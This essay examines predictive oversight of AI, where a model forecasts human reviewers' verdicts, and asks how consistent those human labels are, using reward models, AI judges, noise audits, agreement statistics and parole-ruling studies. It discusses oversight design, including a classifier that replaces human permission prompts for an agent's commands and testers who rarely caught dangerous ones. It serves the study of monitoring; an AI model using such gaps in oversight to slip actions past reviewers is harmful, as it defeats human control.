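# How consistent are the human answers that AI oversight is trained to predict?

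## Oversight by predicted human answers

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks what the system does and can object. Predictive oversight replaces most of those checks with a model, called the predictor, that estimates what a human reviewer would say about an action or an output. The system acts on that estimate, and people review only a sample of cases. Each recorded human answer is called a label, and developers use labels both to train the predictor and to score it.

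AI oversight systems predict a reviewer's answers instead of asking for them mainly because there are too many questions for people to answer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer supervising just their own agent this way must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* discusses future systems that would check every plan they consider against a supervisor's approval. It estimates that this would take billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than anyone could hire people to make. Speed also matters, because a careful person may need an hour to give an answer that a machine needs in a second.

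### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote two of the main papers on training AI from human feedback, described the purest form of this kind of oversight in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. He begins with three familiar arrangements. A fully autonomous system runs without supervision. With a human in the loop, the system does what a person tells it to do. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and may override it. He then adds a fourth, in which the system very occasionally consults a human and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

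1. The system reaches a point where it needs human feedback, and flips a heavily biased coin. In Christiano's example the coin comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 flips.
2. On heads, a human receives the relevant context and gives a verdict, possibly long after the system has acted.
3. On tails, the system consults nobody.
4. In both cases the system predicts the verdict that the human would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and it uses that prediction in deciding what to do.

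In the last step, the system acts on the prediction without waiting for the person, even when the coin lands heads. The real review provides a definite answer to check the prediction against. As long as the predictor cannot tell how the coin will land, "what would the human say if asked?" is an ordinary conditional forecast, which is tested on the rare occasions when the coin lands heads. At Christiano's rate, a system that made a million decisions a day would generate about ten real reviews a day.

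Christiano gives two reasons not to cut the reviews to zero. First, an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. This is a weak constraint, because one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs data, and how much it needs depends on how much it has already learned about people. Anyone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can guess the reaction to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor lacks that background and may need regular answers from the overseer.

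Rarity also buys time. A person who reviews ten decisions a day can spend far longer on each than a person who must approve every one, and Christiano expects human error to fall as a result. The reviewer could even be a committee or, at the extreme, a whole electorate. (Whether longer thought also makes people answer more consistently is a separate empirical question.)

Christiano's central claim about safety is that, given a strong predictor, the system fails only if the predictor gets the human wrong or if human oversight would have allowed the same failure. With a weak predictor, the system may make mistakes that a person would have caught, but it will not fail because its goals differ from the overseer's. Christiano does not treat prediction errors as negligible. The summary of his research grant, Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists harm from wrongly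 predicting the operator as one of two problems to solve. The other is how people can oversee matters too complex for them to reason about unaided.

Yudkowsky (2015), another early writer on AI safety, discussed much the same claim with Christiano and accepted it only with conditions. One was that people must behave the same when the previous 99 questions took place only in simulation. Someone who has lived through those exchanges may answer the hundredth question differently from someone who has not. Another was that the predictions must be "really actually accurate", which requires more than being reasonable given past data. Suppose a human has a 1% chance of making some important remark in each round. The best guess for any single round is that the human will not make it, so a hundred such guesses, each reasonable, will never include the remark. Yet if the rounds are independent, a real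 human would make it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This case is hard to place in Christiano's scheme. The problem arises when a human's behaviour varies and the predictor outputs only the most likely behaviour.

### Reward models and AI judges

Nobody needs to wait for powerful autonomous machines to see predicted answers at work. Reward models have used them for years. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and learns from a numerical reward, often over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes a human far too expensive as the direct source of the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip was better. They then trained a neural network, the reward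 model, to predict the choices, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's forecast is

P(human prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal rewards give a forecast of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The researchers also assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the forecast from P to 0.9P + 0.05 and keeps it from exceeding 95%. So this early system already included a simple model of human inconsistency, in which people make random errors at the same rate however easy the question is.

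*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. A reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer, and the researchers trained the language model to score well with it, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would often have given the opposite label. As in the counterfactual loop, a few real answers are used to predict a great many others. But a reward model shapes behaviour during training rather than approving actions one at a time, and Christiano and colleagues chose which clips to show by looking for disagreement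 among several copies of the predictor, whereas the loop would have chosen at random.

An AI judge is a language model that reads another system's output and gives the verdict a human rater would otherwise give. Developers usually justify a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings on a sample, then let it rate the rest. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experts grading work on realistic professional tasks needed over an hour on average per comparison. The team trained a grading model that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The team still recommends expert grading. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports 86.7% agreement between judge and human and 88.9% between two humans. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) treats a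 judge whose agreement with people falls within the range of agreement among people as fit to score a whole benchmark.

Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is natural, but it sets a lower standard when people agree less. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models abandon their position under attack, two people labelled the same 30 items with a kappa of 0.395 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The judge's kappa with the same people was between 0.405 and 0.469, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. The paper plausibly attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases near the boundary between labels, but matching such low human agreement is still a modest achievement.

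### One question, five reviewers

All of these methods rely on a phrase like "what the human would say", which implies that each question has one human answer for the predictor to find. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that human answers enter every stage of alignment training, yet researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the cognitive and social properties of those answers. The assumption that each question has a single answer deserves study too.

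Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's file storage proposes to delete a batch of old backups to free up space. Five reviewers each judge whether the action is acceptable, yes or no. Six weeks later, they judge it again with the same information, and none of them remembers the first time. Their answers might be as follows.

| Reviewer | First time | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
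| B | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no |
| D | no | no |
| E | no | no |

Four of the five gave the same answer twice, but C's change of mind turned a three-to-two majority for deletion into a three-to-two majority against it. A predictor that outputs "yes" is right by the first majority and wrong by the second, though neither the predictor nor the proposed deletion changed. It matches A's answer both times and never matches E's.

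Suppose the agent deletes the backups because the predicted answer was "yes", and the company regrets it. By the first set of answers, the panel would also have approved the deletion, so the fault lies with human oversight. By the second set, the panel would have stopped it, so the fault lies with the predictor. If the coin had sent the case to C alone, where the fault lies would have depended on the week in which C was asked. Christiano's division of failures requires a fact about what the human overseers would have answered, but here they might have answered either way. A designer can restore the division by stipulating which answer counts, such as the majority's or one person's most frequent answer, but that choice needs to be justified.

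None of this shows that the assumption does much harm in practice. If real reviewers seldom behave like C and real panels seldom split three to two, "the human answer" is a harmless simplification. Finding out would require measuring how often each happens.

### Being right and being consistent

Suppose next that one of the backups was the only copy of a client's records, so the correct answer was "no" on both occasions. D and E were right both times, A and B were wrong both times, and C was right once. If a yes/no question has a correct answer and nothing relevant has changed, a person who answers it both ways must have been wrong at least once. But consistent answers can also be wrong, as A's and B's were.

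Human answers were mostly consistent in a large experiment by Anthropic. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that only 13.6% of the testers caught it. Two testers picked at random would therefore have responded alike about 77% of the time, nearly always by approving. A predictor that always answered "approve" would have matched 86% of the human answers to these prompts without stopping any of the dangerous commands. In ordinary use, where most commands are probably safe, users approve 97% of prompts, so the same predictor would match even more of their answers.

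Anthropic now lets an automated classifier handle these approvals by default for many users, and in the experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the classifier as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". It does so by applying written criteria about what is dangerous and what the user has authorised. If it had instead accurately predicted what the user would click, it would have let most of the dangerous commands through.

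The testers' record does not show how well a careful reviewer would do. They worked through long runs of prompts, and the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When Claude Code users see a whole plan rather than a single command, they reject it 39% of the time. Reviewers in the counterfactual loop would not have to work through long runs, and Anthropic warns against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

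Panels of reviewers also make many mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 safety-relevant questions to people recruited online and took the most common answer among three raters per question. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, so a model that predicted them perfectly would have been wrong on more than a third of the questions. The team had deliberately looked for tasks that both people and models find difficult, so the figure does not show how often people make mistakes in general.

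Shi and colleagues could count errors because they chose questions with reliable reference answers. These served as the ground truth, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a predictor. Reward models and AI judges mostly work where no such answer key exists, so the human label becomes the ground truth. In the backups case, C's first "yes" would look the same as A's in the training data. Without an answer key, nobody can tell from the labels alone which reviewer is mistaken, but asking both of them again would show which one is inconsistent.

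## How consistency is measured

In the backups example, five reviewers answered one question twice. Within-person agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. It was 80%, because four of the five gave the same answer both times. Between-person agreement is how often two people give the same answer to the same item. It was 40%, because four of the ten possible pairs of reviewers agreed in each round.

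These figures don't show what caused the disagreement. E may be strict about everything or may worry about backups in particular, and C may have been tired on one of the two days. A company would want to know the cause, because training reviewers to be less strict wouldn't help one who was tired. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about inconsistent professional judgment, offers a way to separate such causes.

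### Splitting error into parts

Kahneman and his co-authors call the average error in a set of judgments bias, and unwanted variation among judgments of the same case noise. They compare noise to the scatter of bullet holes seen from the back of a shooting target, where the spread is visible but the bull's-eye is not. Likewise, researchers can measure noise by collecting several judgments of one case, without knowing the correct answer. They also need the correct answer to measure bias.

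Three equations link the parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count for much more than small ones. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments of a case, which is roughly their typical distance from the average judgment. System noise is the noise among all the people who might judge a case for an organisation. Level noise is the part that arises because some people are more severe or generous on average than others. Pattern noise is the system noise that remains after allowing for those averages. Part of it is stable, because people have lasting differences in how they react to particular cases. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as mood or fatigue.

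Suppose the company with the backups asks three other reviewers, F, G and H, to estimate the percentage of files in each of three batches that somebody still needs. Six weeks later, they estimate again. A full check then gives the true percentages.

| Reviewer | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 32, 26 | 24, 30 | 43, 43 | 33 |
| G | 14, 14 | 33, 27 | 43, 49 | 30 |
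| H | 14, 20 | 33, 33 | 34, 28 | 27 |
| Average estimate | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| True value | 12 | 22 | 32 | 22 |

1. The average estimate is 8 points too high for every batch, so bias² is 64.
2. For system noise, take the distance of each of the 18 estimates from its batch average, square it, and average the squares. The result is 36, so system noise is 6 points.
3. The reviewers' own averages lie 3 points above, exactly at, and 3 points below the overall average of 30. Level noise² is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6.
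4. If F were simply 3 points higher than the average reviewer, F's estimates for batch 1 would average 23. They average 29, which is 6 points more. The same calculation for all nine combinations of reviewer and batch gives gaps of 6 points in six of them and none in the other three. Stable pattern noise² is (6 × 36) / 9 = 24.
5. In six of the nine combinations, the two estimates lie 3 points either side of their average, and in the other three they are identical. Occasion noise² is (6 × 9) / 9 = 6.

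The parts add up as the equations require. Level, stable pattern and occasion noise give 6 + 24 + 6 = 36, and adding the squared bias gives 100, which is also the average of the 18 squared errors. If the company had asked only once, it would have found pattern noise² of 30 and had no way to split it. (The example treats these 18 estimates as all there are. In a real sample, the average of two answers still contains some occasion noise, so statisticians correct for the number of answers.)

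Kahneman and colleagues state that reducing noise lowers overall error as much as reducing bias by the same amount. This is true only if the amounts are measured in squared units, or if bias and noise start out equal, as they do in the book's main example. If bias is 8 points and noise is 6, taking 3 points off the noise lowers the mean squared error from 100 to 73, while taking 3 points off the bias lowers it to 61. Their advice to reduce noise still holds, since doing so helps in estimates like these however large the bias is.

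That advice doesn't apply to every yes/no decision. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of wrongly approving a certain deletion. If every reviewer always gave the answer they now give most often, they would be perfectly consistent and would wrongly approve the deletion every time. One kind of mistake can also be much worse than the other, as when deleting a client's only records is compared with keeping a useless file. Kahneman and colleagues note that such imbalances are common in practice, and they restrict the first equation to judgments that aim at a true value.

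Other literature may use different terms or define them differently. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of variation among doctors, none of which discussed noise by that name. Its introduction describes pattern noise as variability in a single professional's decisions, but its table of definitions correctly describes it as variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. G's estimates for batch 1 show the difference. G consistently answered 14 both times, but 14 is 6 points below what G's general level would predict, and that whole gap is pattern noise.

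### The insurance audit

In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same cases to many of its staff, who judge them independently. Kahneman and colleagues describe one at a large insurance company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* reports that it took place in 2015 with 48 underwriters. Underwriters set the premium for insuring a risk, such as fraud at a bank, and claims adjusters estimate what a claim will cost. In ordinary work, whoever is free handles each request, so nobody learns what a colleague would have charged.

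The company's executives wrote detailed descriptions of five representative cases for the underwriters and five for the adjusters. Each employee judged two or three of them alone, and nobody told them that the study was about variation. To compare two employees who had judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the employees' figures by the average of the two.

Most of the executives expected a difference of 10% or less. When the researchers later asked 828 chief executives and senior managers from various industries how much similar expert judgments would differ, the median guess was also 10%. The actual median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. A 55% difference means that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another about $16,700, and half of the pairs were further apart than that. One senior executive estimated the yearly cost of noise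 in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. The managers of an asset management firm then ran a smaller audit, in which 42 experienced investors valued the same stock from a one-page description. The median difference between their valuations was 41%.

Nobody knew the right premium for any of the cases, so the audit could not measure bias, but it could partly separate the types of noise. Level noise made up 20% of the underwriters' system noise (in squared terms), and pattern noise made up 80%. This split is probably rough, because each person priced only two or three cases. Each underwriter also priced a given case only once, so the 80% includes both stable pattern noise and occasion noise. The protocol that Kahneman recommends to other firms, as NBC New York describes it, is similarly small. Executives first write down how much disagreement they expect, and then at least 12 people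 judge two or three realistic cases.

To measure occasion noise separately, researchers must give the same people the same cases more than once. A Princeton group led by Alexander Todorov asked online participants to rate computer-generated faces for qualities such as trustworthiness, then rate the same faces again a week later. Differences between the faces accounted for only 18% of the variance in trustworthiness ratings, and the other 82% was noise. Stable pattern noise was the largest part of the noise, followed by level noise and then occasion noise. Kahneman and colleagues tentatively conclude from this and several other studies that stable pattern noise is generally the largest component. First impressions of faces differ greatly from professional decisions, but the Princeton group also found stable pattern noise to be the largest component when participants judged how severely to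 punish companies in personal injury cases.

### Percent agreement, kappa and reliability

Researchers can measure how far apart two premiums are, but not how far apart a "yes" and a "no" are, so labels need other measures. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the ones researchers use for language data. The simplest is percent agreement, the number of items on which two people chose the same label divided by the number of items they both labelled.

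Percent agreement can make people look more consistent than they are. If two people each approved 95% of an agent's requests at random, they would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa below 0 means that two people agree less often than chance would predict.

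Suppose two reviewers each decide whether to block or allow 100 actions by an AI agent. The table shows two sets of results with the same percent agreement.

| | Blocking is common | Blocking is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both block | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first reviewer blocks | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reviewer blocks | 5 | 5 |
| Both allow | 45 | 89 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
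| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

If each reviewer blocks half of the actions, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. If each blocks 6 in 100, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7%, so the observed 90% agreement is barely better than chance.

Some statisticians regard such low values as a defect of the formula, which James calls the kappa paradox. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.80 for the first set and 0.89 for the second. Kappa seems the better guide for oversight here. When blocking was rare, the two reviewers blocked 11 actions between them but agreed on only one of those. If the review is meant to stop dangerous actions, they are inconsistent on the decisions that matter. The four counts show this more clearly than either coefficient, so researchers should publish them.

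Related coefficients include Fleiss' kappa, for more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha, for data in which some people skipped some items. Researchers often attach words like "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa, but James notes that not everyone accepts these thresholds. The example suggests that this is because a kappa of 0.5 means something different when one answer is rare.

The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the cases judged. In the table of file estimates, the variance of the three batch averages is 66.7 and the square of system noise is 36, so reliability is 66.7 / (66.7 + 36) = 0.65. Reliability limits how well any predictor can match the scores.

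The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give quite different values for the same data. If the company only wants to rank the batches, it doesn't matter that F's estimates are generally high, so level noise can be left out, which raises the figure to 0.69. If the company averages the estimates of three reviewers drawn independently from a large pool with the same amount of noise, the noise² falls to 12 and reliability rises to 0.85. If it always uses the same reviewer and wants to know how well that person's scores would repeat, only occasion noise counts, and the figure is 0.94. A reader who sees "reliability 0.94" may reasonably but wrongly conclude that different reviewers would give nearly the same scores.

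An ordinary correlation is even riskier, because it can be perfect when two reviewers never agree. This would happen if one reviewer's answers were always exactly 10 points higher than the other's.

### What repeat tests get wrong

Asking people to judge the same case twice can understate occasion noise. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone who recognises a case will tend to repeat the earlier answer, both to save effort and to stay consistent. They mention a review of research on professional judgment in which many of the studies had experts judge the same case twice in one session. Unsurprisingly, the experts tended to agree with themselves. If reviewers recognise half the items and always repeat those answers, but agree with themselves only 80% of the time on the rest, their measured consistency will be 90%.

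Researchers can disguise repeated items so that people don't recognize them. Wine judges have tasted the same wines twice without seeing the labels, and fingerprint examiners have received pairs of prints they had judged in earlier casework, with no hint that they had seen them before. Waiting weeks or months between the two judgments also helps.

A long wait creates the opposite problem, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of some backups in March, reads in April about a firm that lost its records after deleting its backups, and rejects the same deletion in May. A repeat test counts this as inconsistency, but the reviewer has learned something and would probably go on rejecting such deletions. Lasting changes like this lower within-person agreement, but they are not occasion noise.

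A third round of questions can help tell the two apart. If a reviewer gives their most common answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, whether they are a week or a year apart. If reviewers are instead changing their views for good, agreement between the first and third rounds will be lower than agreement between neighbouring rounds. Fading memory could produce a similar decline, so the first repeat should come late enough that people have forgotten their original answers.

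The choice of cases can raise or lower the result. Suppose reviewers repeat their answers on 98% of easy items and 70% of hard ones. The same reviewers will show 95% agreement on a test in which nine items in ten are easy, and 84% on a test with equal numbers of each. Reliability also depends on how much the cases differ from one another. If the three batches had averaged 28, 30 and 32 instead of 20, 30 and 40, with the same noise, reliability would have been 0.07 instead of 0.65. A consistency figure therefore applies only to cases like those in the test. For predictive oversight, the relevant cases are the ones the predictor will face, which may be mostly routine with a few hard ones that matter a great deal.

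### A model for labels

When people label items, an odd answer may also occur because the item is unclear. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model of labelling with four sources of variation.

- Item difficulty makes an item hard for everyone. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.
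- Annotator tendency is a lasting trait of the person labelling, such as carelessness or a lack of expertise, that affects many items.
- Momentary variation makes one person label the same item differently at different times.
- Stable differences of interpretation arise when people consistently read an item in their own way. One annotator might call "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time, and another might never do so.

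The simplest version assumes that each item has one correct label. It gives each act of labelling a score,

score = μ + β + ρ + σ,

where μ stands for the item's true label, β for its difficulty, ρ for the annotator's tendency and σ for momentary variation. A standard S-shaped curve then converts the score into the probability of a correct label. To allow for differences of interpretation, Chew and colleagues replace μ with μ + δ, where δ belongs to one annotator's reading of one item.

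Three of these terms roughly correspond to the parts of noise described earlier: ρ to level noise, δ to stable pattern noise and σ to occasion noise. The two approaches differ mainly over δ. Kahneman and colleagues treat lasting personal differences as noise because they have in mind organisations whose judges are supposed to be interchangeable. Chew and colleagues allow that two annotators who consistently disagree may both be right by reasonable standards. Which view suits an oversight system depends on what the system is for.

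Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 language-inference items. Each item has two statements, and the annotator decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled the items and wrote a reason for each label. In a blinded review two months later, the same four people judged whether each of the pooled labels and reasons made sense.

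The first analysis assumed that each item had one correct label, the one that received the most approvals in the second round. Annotators had about nine times the odds of error on ambiguous items (9.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3 to 11.2). For a typical annotator in the fitted model, this raises the probability of error from about 6% to about 35%. Sentence length and the number of shared words made almost no difference.

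The second analysis counted an error only when an annotator later rejected their own label and reason. The odds of error were now lower for ambiguous items, at 0.68 times those for other items. Annotators apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous items even where others disagreed. Differences between items nearly vanished, while differences between annotators became large. Chew and colleagues conclude that lasting differences between people explain the disagreement in VariErr better than a single shared truth with random mistakes.

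The ninefold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the link between ambiguity and error is built into how Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. An item therefore became ambiguous if someone departed from the consensus label and even one person later accepted that departure. On the remaining items, the only departures from consensus were labels that were not accepted later, not even by the people who gave them. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this and describe ambiguity as a diagnostic, not a cause. Because the measure depends on annotations, a developer could not use it to spot difficult items before people have labelled them.

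Part of the evidence for stable differences of interpretation comes from a third analysis, of 7,710 judgments, in which some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more readily than other pairs did. But there were only four annotators, and the 16 pairings include the four in which people judged their own work, so some of the effect may come from people favoring their own labels.

The evidence on momentary variation is the weakest. Chew and colleagues report a small amount of it between two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring a single round of labelling, and they differ only where an annotator later rejected their own reason. Rereading one's own argument is also a poor test of consistency, since a person may recognise it or find it persuasive again. Measuring how much these annotators vary from day to day would require having them label the same items again without seeing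 their earlier answers.

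## Why the same person answers differently

Reviewer C in the backups example approved a deletion and then rejected it six weeks later, with the same information both times. C may still have been careful. If the reasons for and against seemed almost equally strong, a small difference between the two days could have changed the answer.

### A model of one answer

Suppose m is how acceptable the action in a case seems to a reviewer, averaged over many occasions. On any one occasion, the reviewer's impression differs from m by a random amount e, which might depend on their mood or on which detail they noticed first. The reviewer says "yes" if m + e is above a cutoff c.

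If e follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s, then

P(yes) = P(e > c − m) = Φ((m − c) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The second step works because the curve is symmetrical. If this probability is p, and the two occasions are independent, the reviewer gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Distance above the cutoff, in standard deviations | Chance of "yes" | Chance that two answers differ |
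|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Reviewers change their answers nearly 200 times as often on a case right at the cutoff as on one three standard deviations away, so a few cases can cause most of the inconsistency. If a tenth of a reviewer's cases lie at the cutoff and the rest lie three standard deviations from it, the reviewer will repeat 95% of their answers, and about 95% of the changes will come from the cases at the cutoff.

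The cutoff can also move. Suppose C is stricter than usual one afternoon, by half a standard deviation. The chance of "yes" falls from 50% to 31% for a case at the usual cutoff, but only from 99.9% to 99.4% for a case three standard deviations above it. The stricter cutoff makes "yes" less likely for every case that afternoon, whereas e varies separately for each case. If the cutoff drifts from one occasion to another with standard deviation d, the formula still works with √(s² + d²) in place of s. If d is three quarters of s, a case at distance s from the usual cutoff would get two different answers 33% of the time instead of 27%.

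### Answers without an opinion

The model assumes that the reviewer has a settled view of the case, even if it is a little blurred. Survey research suggests that people sometimes answer without one.

In the late 1950s, a survey asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, by the political scientist Philip Converse, reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side the next time, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their party loyalties were far more stable. The least stable answers concerned the role of government and private business in areas like housing and utilities. Converse suspected that many people thought about this issue only when interviewed. Such answers, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, became known as non-attitudes.

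An extreme version of this idea divides the public into people who never change their answer and people who guess. For 65% of people to give the same answer twice, 70% must be guessing, because half of the guessers would repeat their answer by chance, as would the 30% who never change. But 65% would also repeat their answer if everyone had an opinion and gave their usual answer 77% of the time. A third round of questions would hardly help to tell these explanations apart, because either way 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. Over ten rounds, about 30% of people would give identical answers if the rest were guessing, compared with only 8% if everyone gave their usual answer 77% of the time.

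The survey had only three rounds, so its results were open to dispute. A 1974 reply to Converse, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same data and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argued that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

Two other accounts explain how that might happen. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss them alongside Converse's and apply all three to the human ratings that developers use to train AI. In one of the two, the political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose C has ten considerations about deleting old backups, seven of them in favour. If C answers from one picked at random, C says "yes" 70% of the time and, if asked twice, gives the same answer 58% of the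 time. If C picks three at random and goes with the majority, these figures rise to 82% and 70%. A news story about lost records could change the odds by making one of the objections easier to recall.

Zaller later acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes, which are harder to shape and which people may be unable to put into words in a survey. People who answer inconsistently may therefore have more settled views than they appear to.

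The other account comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct a preference while answering, so the form of the question affects the answer. People may choose A over B, yet give B the higher score when they rate the two on a scale. They also respond differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate rather than a 90% survival rate.

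The three accounts lead to different expectations about a repeat test.

| Account | If the same question comes again | What a predictor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Agreement is close to chance | Almost nothing, except habits such as a preference for "yes" |
| Sampled considerations | The usual answer is more common, but recent reminders can change the odds | How often the person says "yes" |
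| Constructed preference | Agreement may be high if the wording and format stay the same, and fall if they change | The answer to that form of the question |

Repeating one item can't show whether a person has no opinion or has a clear standard but finds the case borderline, since either way they may answer "yes" half the time. Changing the case would help, because as the deletion becomes obviously safe or reckless, C's answers should become almost completely consistent if C has a standard and stay near chance if C has no opinion.

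Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding or giving less weight to answers that look like non-attitudes. If applied to single items, this could remove sensible answers to hard questions. They recognise that inconsistency can be informative. For example, they say that preferring one AI answer to another in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth training on. They also think people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better, but are more doubtful about ratings of things like harm or political neutrality.

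### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known attempt to find small differences between occasions that change a person's answers is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 requests a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped for a morning snack and lunch. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

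The judges did not see the details of a case until the prisoner appeared, so they could not have timed their breaks around the merits of the next case. The order of cases depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. Prisoners heard early in a session still had an advantage after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and plans for rehabilitation. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier option of leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings seemed to require more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

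Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings had told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, and these prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

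Glöckner's own objection is that scheduling alone could make the approval rate fall before each break and jump after it. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly at any hour, but who takes a break instead of starting a case that looks too long for the time left. Favourable rulings take longer, so this judge more often leaves them until after the break. With five minutes left in a simulated session, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, only about 13% of the cases that fit would receive one.

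This explanation requires the judges to have had some idea of how long the next case would take, and they may not have. But Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, and Glöckner found that this could produce a smaller decline even if the judges had no foresight. He estimated that such effects could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points. They could not easily explain why approvals were also high at the start of the day.

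Newer data suggest a real but smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 other rulings from the same parole system and found that the approval rate fell from 60% to around 30% over a session. Prisoners with lawyers tended to appear earlier, but the rate declined for prisoners with and without lawyers. If Glöckner's explanation were the main one, cases should have been shorter towards the end of a session, but they were not. Leaving out the last three cases of each session reduced the decline but did not remove it.

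Part of the difference between 65 points and 30 may come from how the two studies treated postponed decisions. The original study counted them as rejections, and they made up almost half of that category. Meier and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis and found that postponements became more common later in a session.

The judges in this system probably became harder to persuade as a session went on, though by less than half as much as the original figures suggested. Two of the original researchers also worked on the newer study, so no independent team has confirmed it yet. Hunger, tiredness and mood remain possible causes. Glöckner notes that when 23 laboratories tested whether mental effort impairs self-control on a later task, they found an effect close to zero. The pattern also may not hold elsewhere. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which American asylum judges were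 less likely to grant asylum to the people they heard earlier in the day.

### The previous case

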